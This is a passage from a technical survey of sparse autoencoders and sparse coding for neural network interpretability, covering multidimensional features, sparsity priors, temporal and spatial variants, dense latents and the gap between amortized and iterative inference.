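So far, each feature has been a single direction with a strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that a single direction can't represent. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Otherwise it is irreducible.

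The days of the week are one example of this failure. Day k can be represented by the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) on a circle, with Monday as day 0. The two coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and both are nonzero on every day except Monday. Adding two days also gives the wrong meaning. The sum of the Monday and Wednesday vectors points exactly at Tuesday, with length 1.25, so decoding it by angle would give a stronger Tuesday instead of two separate days.

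Engels and colleagues found such circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped dictionary elements that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, a small, older language model, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked, the circle for days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. The radius varied as a kind of intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

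They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They also moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. When they tried many radii and angles in Mistral, the predicted day followed the angle. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

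The positions between the days also appear to be meaningful. In Mistral, the representation of "very early on Monday" was shifted towards Sunday, and that of "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. A dictionary of single directions has to split a continuous feature like this across several elements.

Engels and colleagues still treat activations as sums, but as sums of low-dimensional parts rather than of single directions. They regard their features as linear in the sense that each occupies a small flat subspace. They found few interpretable examples, and leave open whether this is because such features are rare or because the method is weak.

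### Information carried by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where direction alone is not enough. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. Networks of every size they tested learned the task, with 95% to 100% accuracy.

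The smallest networks stored the order of the tokens by scaling each token's vector according to its position. Decimal numbers work similarly, with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 turning the digits 3, 7 and 2 into 3.72. Changing the middle digit to 5 means adding 0.1 × (5 − 7). Csordás and colleagues did the same with vectors, adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position being changed. They compared this edit with two others that assume a separate subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each edit.

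| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The parts still add up in this code, as they do in 3.72, but features don't each have their own direction, because the same token at two positions is represented by the same direction at two different magnitudes. A dictionary with one element per token could reconstruct the state, but the order of the tokens would be recorded only in the exact values of the coefficients.

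The result contradicts the strong claim that networks use only linear features, but it is limited evidence about language models. The networks were small and recurrent, and the larger ones gave each position its own subspace. Normalization alone would not prevent a transformer from using such a code, because dividing the whole vector by one number preserves the ratios between the scales.

### Tests on real activations

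Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested the sparse linear model more directly. They fitted sparse codes by optimization and computed a score by dividing the total loss by λ times the average largest coefficient. If the reconstruction is perfect and all active coefficients are equal, the score equals the number of active features. For the data point (3, 4) from the first section, with the code (0, 0, 4.5), the score is (0.25 + 4.5)/4.5, or about 1.06, which is close to the actual count of one active element.

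The score tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 on artificial sparse sums, and it separated three such datasets from three that were not sparse sums. Deng, Tao and Benton then applied it to the token vectors of several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The scores were much lower than for random Gaussian vectors. Activations also looked sparse in every layer of four BERT models, most of all in the first and last.

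This result supports the additive model against the alternatives Deng and colleagues tried. Since token vectors usually start out random, the comparison with Gaussian vectors also suggests that training created some of the structure. But they fitted only sums, so while their test can show that a sparse sum describes activations better than it describes noise, it can't show that a sum describes activations better than a rule with interactions would.

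Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, compare the two rules. They keep the usual encoder but let the decoder add terms for products of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ aᵢaⱼbᵢⱼ + (similar terms for three latents)

Here bᵢⱼ is a vector that appears only when latents i and j are both active, and λ₂ is the learned weight of these terms. Setting the weights of all the product terms to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A separate vector for each pair would need far too many parameters, so all pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64. Tenenbaum and Freeman had already multiplied two sets of coefficients in their work on images in 1996.

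The motivating example is "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". Suppose "star" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has (0, 1, 0), and the activation for "Starbucks" is (1, 1, 1). An ordinary dictionary can add a third element, (0, 0, 1), for the brand. The polynomial decoder can produce the same (0, 0, 1) from the product of "star" and "coffee". Both reconstructions are exact, so we cannot tell from the activation alone which one is right.

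Across four language models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, the product terms raised the average F1 score of classifiers that predict properties from the latents by about 8%, while reconstruction error stayed comparable. The interaction weights were almost uncorrelated with how often two latents occurred together (r = 0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary latents), so they do not just reflect which pairs are frequent. Products are therefore a useful addition to the description. But they would probably have reduced reconstruction error noticeably if activations contained a lot of structure that no sparse sum could capture.

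The new decoder also doesn't fully separate a compound from two things that merely occur together, a failure that Koromilas and colleagues name as a weakness of the additive model. The product depends only on the two coefficients. If "star" and "coffee" have the same values in a sentence about a celebrity's breakfast as in "Starbucks", and no other latent differs, the reconstruction must be the same too, so any distinction has to come from the encoder.

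A stricter test is whether a sum predicts combinations it was not fitted to. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) describes such a test for words, sentences and knowledge graph entries. The test measures how linear the relation between parts and vectors is, then checks whether addition generalizes. It requires a list of parts chosen in advance, which researchers don't have when they fit a sparse autoencoder.

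A network can also store features as a sum and still misread them in combination. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that superposition in real models loses information, even though compressed sensing permits perfect recovery from overlapping directions. If so, the angles between features should predict which combinations of concepts a model gets wrong, with more mistakes when the directions are close together.

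### What would settle the combination rule

For images, one can test a rule for combining parts without fitting a dictionary. Bornschein and colleagues took a photograph of two crossing branches and edited it into two patches, each dominated by one branch. They filtered both patches and combined them, once by taking the sum and once by taking the maximum. The maximum came closer to the original patch, because the front branch blocks the light from the one behind.

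A brain could use an additive code for a world that is not additive, so physics does not determine which rule V1 follows. To find out, Bornschein and colleagues propose recording from simple cells while an animal sees two crossing lines, then each line alone. The additive model predicts a larger difference between the response to the crossing and the responses to the single lines than a non-additive model does.

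In a language model, nobody has the parts separately, and it is not obvious what should count as a part. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) considers the view that the vector for "king" consists of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each to some degree, and questions whether the features that sparse autoencoders find could play this role. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic, which is hard to see as part of the meaning of a word.

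The claim that activations are sums is also empty unless a limited set of features recurs across many texts. Garg and colleagues point out that under linear representation an activation depends on the text only through its feature values. If every distinct text counts as its own feature, any network meets this condition, with one term in each sum. Even when a limited set of features does recur, a good fit is weak evidence about meaning. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be overcomplete, nearly perpendicular and sparse without its elements matching any concept people would recognize.

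The remaining evidence is how later layers use the vector. In the "Starbucks" example, a later unit might respond to the third coordinate regardless of the other two. "Brand" would then be a separate variable, and the ordinary dictionary would describe the network better. With weekdays, Mistral's answers change with the angle, so two unrelated coordinates would be the wrong description even though they reconstruct the same points.

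Different readers of the same vector may also combine its parts differently. An attention module decides how much one token draws on another by a score that multiplies their two activation vectors. If these are sums Σaᵢdᵢ and Σcⱼdⱼ, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(dᵢᵀMdⱼ)

where M is a matrix of learned weights, and normalization and position are left out for simplicity. Each term involves one feature from each token. The effect of a feature on the score thus depends on what the other token contains, even when both activations are exact sums.

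## What the sparsity penalty assumes about the data

The loss trades off accuracy against sparsity. It can also be interpreted in terms of probability, which shows what kind of data the penalty suits.

### The penalty as a prior

Suppose that each data point is a weighted sum of elements plus noise, and that the noise in each of its n numbers is Gaussian with variance σ². Suppose also that each coefficient, before anyone has seen x, follows a Laplace distribution, whose density peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

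p(aⱼ) = (θ/2) exp(−θ|aⱼ|)

This assumption about the coefficients is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the code, times the prior:

p(a | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Da‖²/2σ²) × exp(−θ|a₁|) × … × exp(−θ|aₘ|)

The most probable code minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. Multiplied by 2σ², and without constants, that is

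‖x − Da‖² + 2σ²θ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)

which is the loss from the first section with λ = 2σ²θ. In the example with x = (3, 4), λ = 1 corresponds to σ² = 0.5 and θ = 1. Two of the exact descriptions had coefficients adding up to 7 and 5. Both fit perfectly, so only the prior separates them, and it makes the second e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the first.

Other penalties correspond to other priors. The penalty log(1 + a²), used in the main run of 1996, gives a density proportional to a power of 1/(1 + a²), which makes very large coefficients more likely than the Laplace distribution does. If coefficients cannot be negative, only the right half of the Laplace distribution remains. A coefficient drawn from any of these densities is almost never exactly zero, so the exact zeros in a code come from choosing the single most probable code.

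This derivation assumes independence both within a code and across data points. Within a code, the penalty has a separate term for each coefficient, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so under the prior the value of a₁ carries no information about a₂. Across data points, training adds up the losses, so the prior over all the codes is also a product, and one data point's code carries no information about the next one's. Every coefficient also has the same θ, so under the prior all elements are about equally active.

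Small image patches fit this prior fairly well, because most coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. But the coefficients also depend on one another, because lighting affects them together and a long contour activates several elements along one line.

More data does not weaken the prior, because every data point adds its own penalty term. Even so, the best dictionary can keep features that depend on one another. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet whatever process produced the data. Correlation between two features is harmless if each still covers its full range of values while the other is off. But if two features are never off at the same time and their directions are similar, merging them can lower the loss. Dorrell trained two-element dictionaries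 on artificial data of both kinds, and they kept the true features only when the data met the range condition.

### Tokens that depend on earlier tokens

Sparse autoencoders take their loss from sparse coding, and with it a prior on the coefficients. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives this prior for the common variants. A ReLU autoencoder with the usual sparsity penalty assumes that the coefficients are independent and follow a Laplace distribution. TopK assumes that every token has exactly k active latents and that every set of k latents is equally likely. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token across a batch. All three priors treat tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

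In a story about Harry Potter, most of what is true at one word is still true at the next. Lubana and colleagues measured how much of this continuity appears in the activations of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the activations at up to 100 preceding tokens, which explained up to about 80% of the variance. Because the weights are fitted using the current activation, this measures overlap rather than prediction. Activations from unrelated texts would probably overlap somewhat too.

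Lubana and colleagues also estimated the effective number of dimensions at each position by comparing activations from many texts at that position. If these activations spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, the estimate is r. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They take this to mean that later tokens need more latents, which would conflict with a fixed number per token. This inference is indirect, because a collection of texts in which each activation contains just one of ten perpendicular features also has ten dimensions.

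Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary:

x = D(predictable code) + D(novel code)

An attention layer computes the predictable code as a weighted average over earlier tokens, using weights that depend partly on the current activation. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code from the remainder. Sparsity applies only to the novel code, so the independence assumption now covers only the part of the activation that the context does not predict.

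Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and ordinary autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The methods reconstructed the activations about equally well, and on web text both Temporal Feature Analysis and BatchTopK explained 79% of the variance. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. Much of the predictable part must therefore be nearly the same from token to token. Its 80% share is a different quantity from the 80% of variance in the earlier measurement, although Lubana and colleagues present the two as consistent.

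The predictable code did pick up structure that ordinary codes missed:

- In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote and divided into events, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Ordinary codes were mostly dissimilar in both cases.
- "The old man the boat" misleads readers, because "man" turns out to be the verb. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, whereas clustering ordinary codes followed the misleading one.
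- In chat transcripts, only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's.

Smoothness alone is weak evidence, since a code built by averaging over earlier tokens necessarily changes slowly. A test with an intervention is more informative. Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a 3 × 3 grid, took a random walk over it, and gave the model the resulting string of words. After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the grid's structure, which it could only have inferred from the string. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word on the grid. With predictable codes, the next prediction moved to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. The edit failed for the other five, but no other code allowed it for any word.

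They acknowledge that using one attention layer may limit which dependencies the method can find, that the novel codes may still depend on one another, and that the method still needs larger tests with interventions.

### Patches that depend on their neighbours

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to vision transformers in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They studied DINOv2, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and produces an activation of 768 numbers for each patch. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the latent for an object is often inactive in some patches inside the object, and different latents are active in neighbouring patches of the same region.

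They trace this partly to a symmetry of the loss. If the 256 patches of an image are shuffled and each code stays with its activation, every patch contributes the same squared error and the same penalty, so the total does not change. The loss therefore cannot favour a latent that covers one connected region over a latent that covers the same number of scattered patches. The proof also applies to the tokens of a text and to the 1996 program.

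The symmetry would not matter if position were irrelevant to the activations. To test this, Mencattini and colleagues compared how well a patch's neighbours and an equal number of random patches from the same image explained its activation. The neighbours explained more. The random patches control for what the whole image has in common, so the difference is due to position. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones in every layer.

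Spatial-SAE divides the code of each patch into a smooth part and an "innovation" part. An attention layer estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and a second encoder encodes what remains. The loss has an extra term for the smooth part, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring codes. If a latent has the values (1, 1, 0) on three patches in a row, the usual sparsity penalty is 2 and the new term is 1. Changing the values to (1, 0, 1) leaves the usual penalty at 2 but raises the new term to 2, because the active patches are no longer adjacent. The term has the opposite sign for the innovation part, so the loss falls when neighbouring codes differ, and a penalty on the size of that part stops the loss from falling without limit.

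Mencattini and colleagues report that Spatial-SAE recovered known features better in 96% of comparisons on artificial data, averaged over four ways of enforcing sparsity with 300 comparisons each. It did better in every comparison that used TopK or BatchTopK, and in 85% to 88% of those that used ReLU, depending on the measure.

The spatial terms contribute less than these wins suggest. In the artificial tests, Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and innovation parts as separate inputs, while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. In a smaller set of runs with TopK, a model with the separate inputs but no spatial terms beat the standard one in 98% to 99% of 159 configurations. Adding weak spatial terms improved on that model in 91% to 96% of configurations, but with terms ten times as strong, the figure fell to between 64% and 79%. The spatial terms therefore help when their strength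 is tuned.

The true parts are unknown on DINOv2, and the encoder had to estimate them. Mencattini and colleagues scored each dictionary by how well its best latent for each object class matched hand-drawn outlines, and expressed the score as a percentage of a trained linear classifier's score. The table gives this percentage and the share of variance explained, both with TopK.

| Active latents per patch | Standard: variance explained | Standard: match | Spatial-SAE: variance explained | Spatial-SAE: match |
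|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |

With 16 active latents, the match improves by 8 points, but the variance explained drops by 18 points, which is a large loss. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong goal, because at a fixed sparsity a dictionary can reconstruct better by mixing several concepts in one element. They also find that the loss is concentrated in detail that changes sharply from patch to patch. But at settings where both methods explain 61.1% of the variance, the match improves by only 3 points, and the method with the better match uses eight times as many active latents. Hand-drawn outlines are also mostly connected regions, so a method that produces connected regions tends to score better, whether or not the network uses such regions.

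### Latents that are active much of the time

Using the same θ for every coefficient implies that all latents should be active about equally often, and therefore rarely. But trained autoencoders also contain dense latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun et al., 2025) describes latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions.

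Dorrell derives pairs of opposite dictionary elements from the loss, using data that vary along a single direction. If the variable along that direction is active more than half the time, the best dictionary splits it into such a pair.

For example, suppose the variable has the values 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on five tokens. One element with no offset needs coefficients that add up to 25. Moving the offset b to 5 changes the values to −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5. Coefficients cannot be negative, so representing both the positive and negative values takes two opposite elements, but their coefficients add up to only 12. Each element is active on two of the five tokens. If the values are instead 0, 0, 0, 5 and 6, the single element is better, because its coefficients add up to 11, compared with 16 for the pair with an offset of 5.

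The best offset is the median, because it has the smallest total distance to all the values. The median is zero exactly when the variable is inactive more than half the time. This calculation leaves out shrinkage, but the threshold is still one half with shrinkage included, as long as the active values are larger than λ.

The split therefore results from the method, specifically the penalty, the offset and the requirement that coefficients be non-negative. With signed coefficients, as in the 1996 work, one element could represent both sides. An opposite pair doesn't show that the network has two separate features.

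A latent that is active on 40% of tokens incurs the sparsity penalty on each of those tokens, so it survives training only if it greatly reduces reconstruction error. The activations must therefore really vary along its direction. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions of the dense latents from the activations and training a new autoencoder on the result, which suppressed new dense latents. If dense latents were merely a by-product of training, they should have reappeared along other directions.

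Even so, the particular directions may be arbitrary when several dense variables occur together. If the activations form a round Gaussian cloud in some plane, the average penalty is the same for any two perpendicular axes in it. The plane is still a property of the network, but which axes the dictionary uses depends on the training run. Sparse features don't have this problem because their directions can be distinguished from others in the distribution of activations.

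## Finding the code by optimization or by a trained encoder

For a given dictionary, the loss determines which code is best for a data point, but not how to find it. Sparse coding searches for the code separately for each data point, which is called iterative inference. A sparse autoencoder computes the code in a single pass through its encoder, which is called amortized inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the data points. The resulting drop in code quality is called the amortization gap.

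### A gradient step, then a threshold

A standard search method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. FISTA, which Yun and colleagues used on BERT, is a faster version. ISTA starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats two moves:

1. It matches each element against the leftover error x − Da (by taking their inner product) and adds a fixed fraction of the match to that element's coefficient. This is a gradient step on the squared error.
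2. It moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold. Coefficients smaller than the threshold become exactly zero.

Take the elements d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) again, with the data point x = (1.2, 1.6). One exact description is 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, whose coefficients add up to 2.8. Another is 2d₃, with a total of only 2. With λ = 1 and a step that adds half of each match, the threshold is 0.25, and ISTA goes through these values:

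| Step | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

All three coefficients become positive in the first step, because all three elements match x and nothing has been subtracted yet. After that, each element can gain only from what the others leave unexplained. The third element matches the remaining error best, and its coefficient gains 0.3 in the second step, more than the 0.25 that the threshold removes. The first two coefficients gain less than 0.25 per step, so they shrink to zero. The third coefficient ends at 1.5 rather than 2 because of shrinkage.

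Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call this effect explaining away. They combine both moves in one formula:

new a = h(Dᵀx/L + Sa), with S = I − DᵀD/L

Here h applies the threshold, I is the identity matrix, and L sets the step size (L = 2 in the example). They call S the mutual inhibition matrix. In the example, each unit of a₃ subtracts 0.3 from the first coefficient's total and 0.4 from the second's. The first two elements are perpendicular, so they do not inhibit each other.

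A network of cells could do something similar. Olshausen's lecture slides, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, show a circuit in which the image excites each unit, active neighbours inhibit it, and a threshold determines its output.

### One pass instead of many

Gregor and LeCun note that even FISTA may need several dozen steps to find an accurate code, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a range of 100 to 300. Each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to compute Da and once to compare the remaining error with the dictionary elements. An SAE encoder needs only one multiplication of the same size, so a search of 100 steps takes up to 200 times as much computation. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder would need 8 billion of these multiplications and the search up to 1.6 trillion.

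Bricken and colleagues also had a scientific reason for choosing a simple encoder, as they worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the transformer itself does not use. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt reply in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that one layer is too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. But that is about how the network produces a feature, and the worry was about how later layers read it, which they may well do in a single step.

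Trained encoders were used for sparse coding before they were applied to language models. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010) used one because the computation required for optimization had limited the use of sparse coding in object recognition. The encoder was a linear map followed by a smooth nonlinearity on each unit. Gregor and LeCun found its codes crude. If two dictionary elements are edges at nearly the same angle, such an encoder activates both for an edge that one of them could represent alone.

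Their own encoder, LISTA (learned ISTA), runs a small fixed number of ISTA steps but learns the matrices and thresholds from examples of optimal codes. A variant that updates one coefficient at a time needed a tenth of the computation of the exact algorithm to reach the same approximation error. They explain that learning can beat the original algorithm because the encoder only has to work on inputs like its training data. It may therefore do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

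LISTA also has an easier task than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It starts from a finished dictionary and learns to predict known codes, whereas an SAE has to learn its encoder and dictionary together from the reconstruction error.

### What one layer cannot compute

In the three-element example, a ReLU encoder cannot have a unit that responds only to d₃. Suppose that only one element is present at a time, at any positive strength, and that the unit for d₃ outputs ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c). For the output to be zero on d₁ at every strength, we need w₁ ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0. For it to be zero on d₂ as well, we need w₂ ≤ 0. But both entries of d₃ are positive, so the output is then zero on d₃ too.

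Limiting the strengths helps somewhat. If d₁ and d₂ never exceed strength A, the best choice is to make the unit fire when x₁ + x₂ > A. At strength t, d₃ gives x₁ + x₂ = 1.4t, so the unit fires only when t exceeds A/1.4, or about 0.71A. With A = 3, the unit would miss x = (1.2, 1.6), where the sum is only 2.8, although optimization finds d₃ there.

This failure depends on the dictionary. Three elements spaced 120° apart in the plane would cause no trouble, because each matches the other two negatively and a ReLU removes negative values. O'Neill and colleagues prove that no such arrangement helps once features can occur together. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

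- There are N features, of which at most K are active at once, with K ≥ 2, and every such combination can occur.
- A linear map compresses them into M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K).
- The map approximately preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so that compressed sensing can recover the codes.

Under these conditions, an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover every code exactly.

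The proof assumes no offsets or negative coefficients. When feature i is active at strength 1, unit i must output 1 whether or not feature j is also active. The two features' contributions add before the nonlinearity, so feature j must contribute exactly zero to unit i. This is true of every pair, so the N units would need N independent linear responses. But they all take the same M numbers as input, which allow at most M. In the example, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so a unit that receives nothing from d₁ or d₂ also receives nothing from d₃.

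The argument depends on the exact values of the active units, not on how the other units are set to zero, so it also applies to TopK and JumpReLU. JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Either method may still select the right latents.

The theorem does not quantify the gap. Its criterion for success is exact recovery of every permitted code, including combinations that rarely occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder can succeed with high probability on random codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

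### The size of the gap

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned coefficient with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations. A perfect match scores 1. They compared the one-layer encoder with a deeper encoder, an MLP, and with optimization in three situations:

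- When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder.
- When the true dictionary was given, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Optimization that started from the SAE's codes scored highest.
- When both had to be learned, sparse coding predicted the codes over 10% better than the other methods and learned a dictionary about 10% better than the SAE's. Optimization on the dictionary that the SAE had learned scored about the same as the SAE itself.

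The deeper encoder's advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. The ranking of the methods also stayed the same when some features were much more common than others, although sparse coding's lead shrank.

Real activations come with no true codes to compare with. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on GPT-2's layer 9 activations for 406 million tokens, with dictionaries of 16,896 elements. GPT-4o then described each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which examples would activate the latent.

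| | One-layer encoder | MLP encoder | Optimization, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per token | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Median F1 of the predictions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The count for optimization excludes coefficients below 0.00001 because none were exactly zero. Optimization used far fewer coefficients, so its higher error does not make it worse. Its latents were no easier to describe than the SAE's, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to an implementation they had not tuned for this scale. The MLP result is evidence against the idea that stronger encoders produce unreadable features. It does not resolve Bricken and colleagues' concern, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the transformer does not use it.

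### Wrong codes or a wrong dictionary

A code can be poor because the search was poor or because the dictionary elements were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate these two causes using artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, ten of them active at a time. They also tested combinations of features that were absent from training. Whenever the first feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the codes whether the first feature's value was above 0.5.

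In their main experiment, they keep the dictionary of a trained SAE and replace its encoder with FISTA. They compare this with FISTA on the true dictionary (the "oracle") and with DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternately updating the codes and the dictionary elements, as Olshausen and Field did.

| Dictionary | Method for finding codes | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| true | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
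| learned with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

The oracle also reached about 97% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations at every size, so the problem was solvable. Replacing the encoder barely helped in this comparison, and varying the sparsity penalty over three orders of magnitude made little difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder, because many SAE elements point in the wrong directions.

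The TopK autoencoder is an exception. With 100 features, its dictionary elements had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87. In a separate set of runs with 100 features, the MCC of TopK's own codes stayed around 0.35 to 0.45. If the two sets of runs are comparable, TopK's encoder caused more of the error than its dictionary did. Elsewhere in the paper, FISTA on SAE dictionaries improved on the SAE's own codes, mostly for unfamiliar combinations, but stayed far below the oracle.

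DL-FISTA does not solve the problem when there are many features. Its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and with 5,000 features neither it nor the SAEs found the right directions. These failures may be partly due to a shortage of data, because the runs used only 5,000 training samples. With 5,000 features and ten active per sample, each feature appeared about ten times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features, where DL-FISTA reached about 0.98 after 1,000 samples and the SAEs did not catch up even with 100,000.

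They also tested real activations from two language models, using 2,048 dictionary elements for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. A classifier used each method's codes to sort texts from eight datasets, for example by topic or sentiment.

| Average accuracy | Raw activations | SAE codes | DL-FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

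On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. The margins over raw activations are tiny, and the test contained no deliberately unfamiliar combinations. DL-FISTA differs from an SAE in both its dictionary and how it finds the code, so these results cannot show which of the two explains its advantage over the autoencoder.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The theorem shows that a one-layer encoder falls short even with the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that SAEs usually lack the right dictionary, so a better search for the code can help only a little. The experiments of O'Neill and colleagues fit both findings, since optimization helped with the true dictionary but not with the SAE's.

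The encoder may also have caused the bad dictionary during training, and replacing it afterward cannot rule this out. Each training update changes an element in proportion to its coefficient, so a wrong code changes the wrong elements. DL-FISTA, which uses optimized codes throughout training, learned much better dictionaries than most SAEs when there were few features. The papers disagree about what to improve first. O'Neill and colleagues recommend stronger encoders, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues want better ways of learning large dictionaries.

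### An element and the filter that detects it

A unit's filter is the set of weights it applies to the input to compute its activity. When elements overlap, the filter generally differs from the unit's element. For example, the probe for "cat" had to be perpendicular to "happy", so it could not point along the "cat" element.

In the sparse coding model of V1, cells compete, so no fixed filter gives a cell's response. Suppose an experimenter maps the cell for d₃ with single spots of light, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at any brightness. The map will be empty, because d₁ and d₂ match these spots better and the cell for d₃ does not respond. Yet the same cell responds strongly to (1.2, 1.6). The effect is weaker in real image dictionaries, because their elements are much wider than a single spot, but a map made with single spots can still miss part of how a cell responds to several things at once.

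An SAE latent does have a fixed filter, which is its row of encoder weights, and its element is its decoder vector. In the example with strengths limited to A, the best filter for d₃ points along (1, 1) rather than (0.6, 0.8), because it has to exclude both rivals equally. If the latent's output rises one-for-one with t, it is ReLU(t − 0.71A), which is too small by 0.71A whenever the latent is active. JumpReLU can return t itself above the threshold, but it still returns zero when t is below 0.71A.

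A latent's encoder row and offset determine which inputs activate it, although in TopK this also depends on the other latents. Its decoder vector is the estimate of the feature's direction, which is why Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared decoder vectors with the true dictionary.

### The shape of the region where a latent is active

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "receptive field" for the set of all activations that make a latent active. This set is a region of activation space rather than a pattern of light, and they show that its shape depends on the type of encoder.

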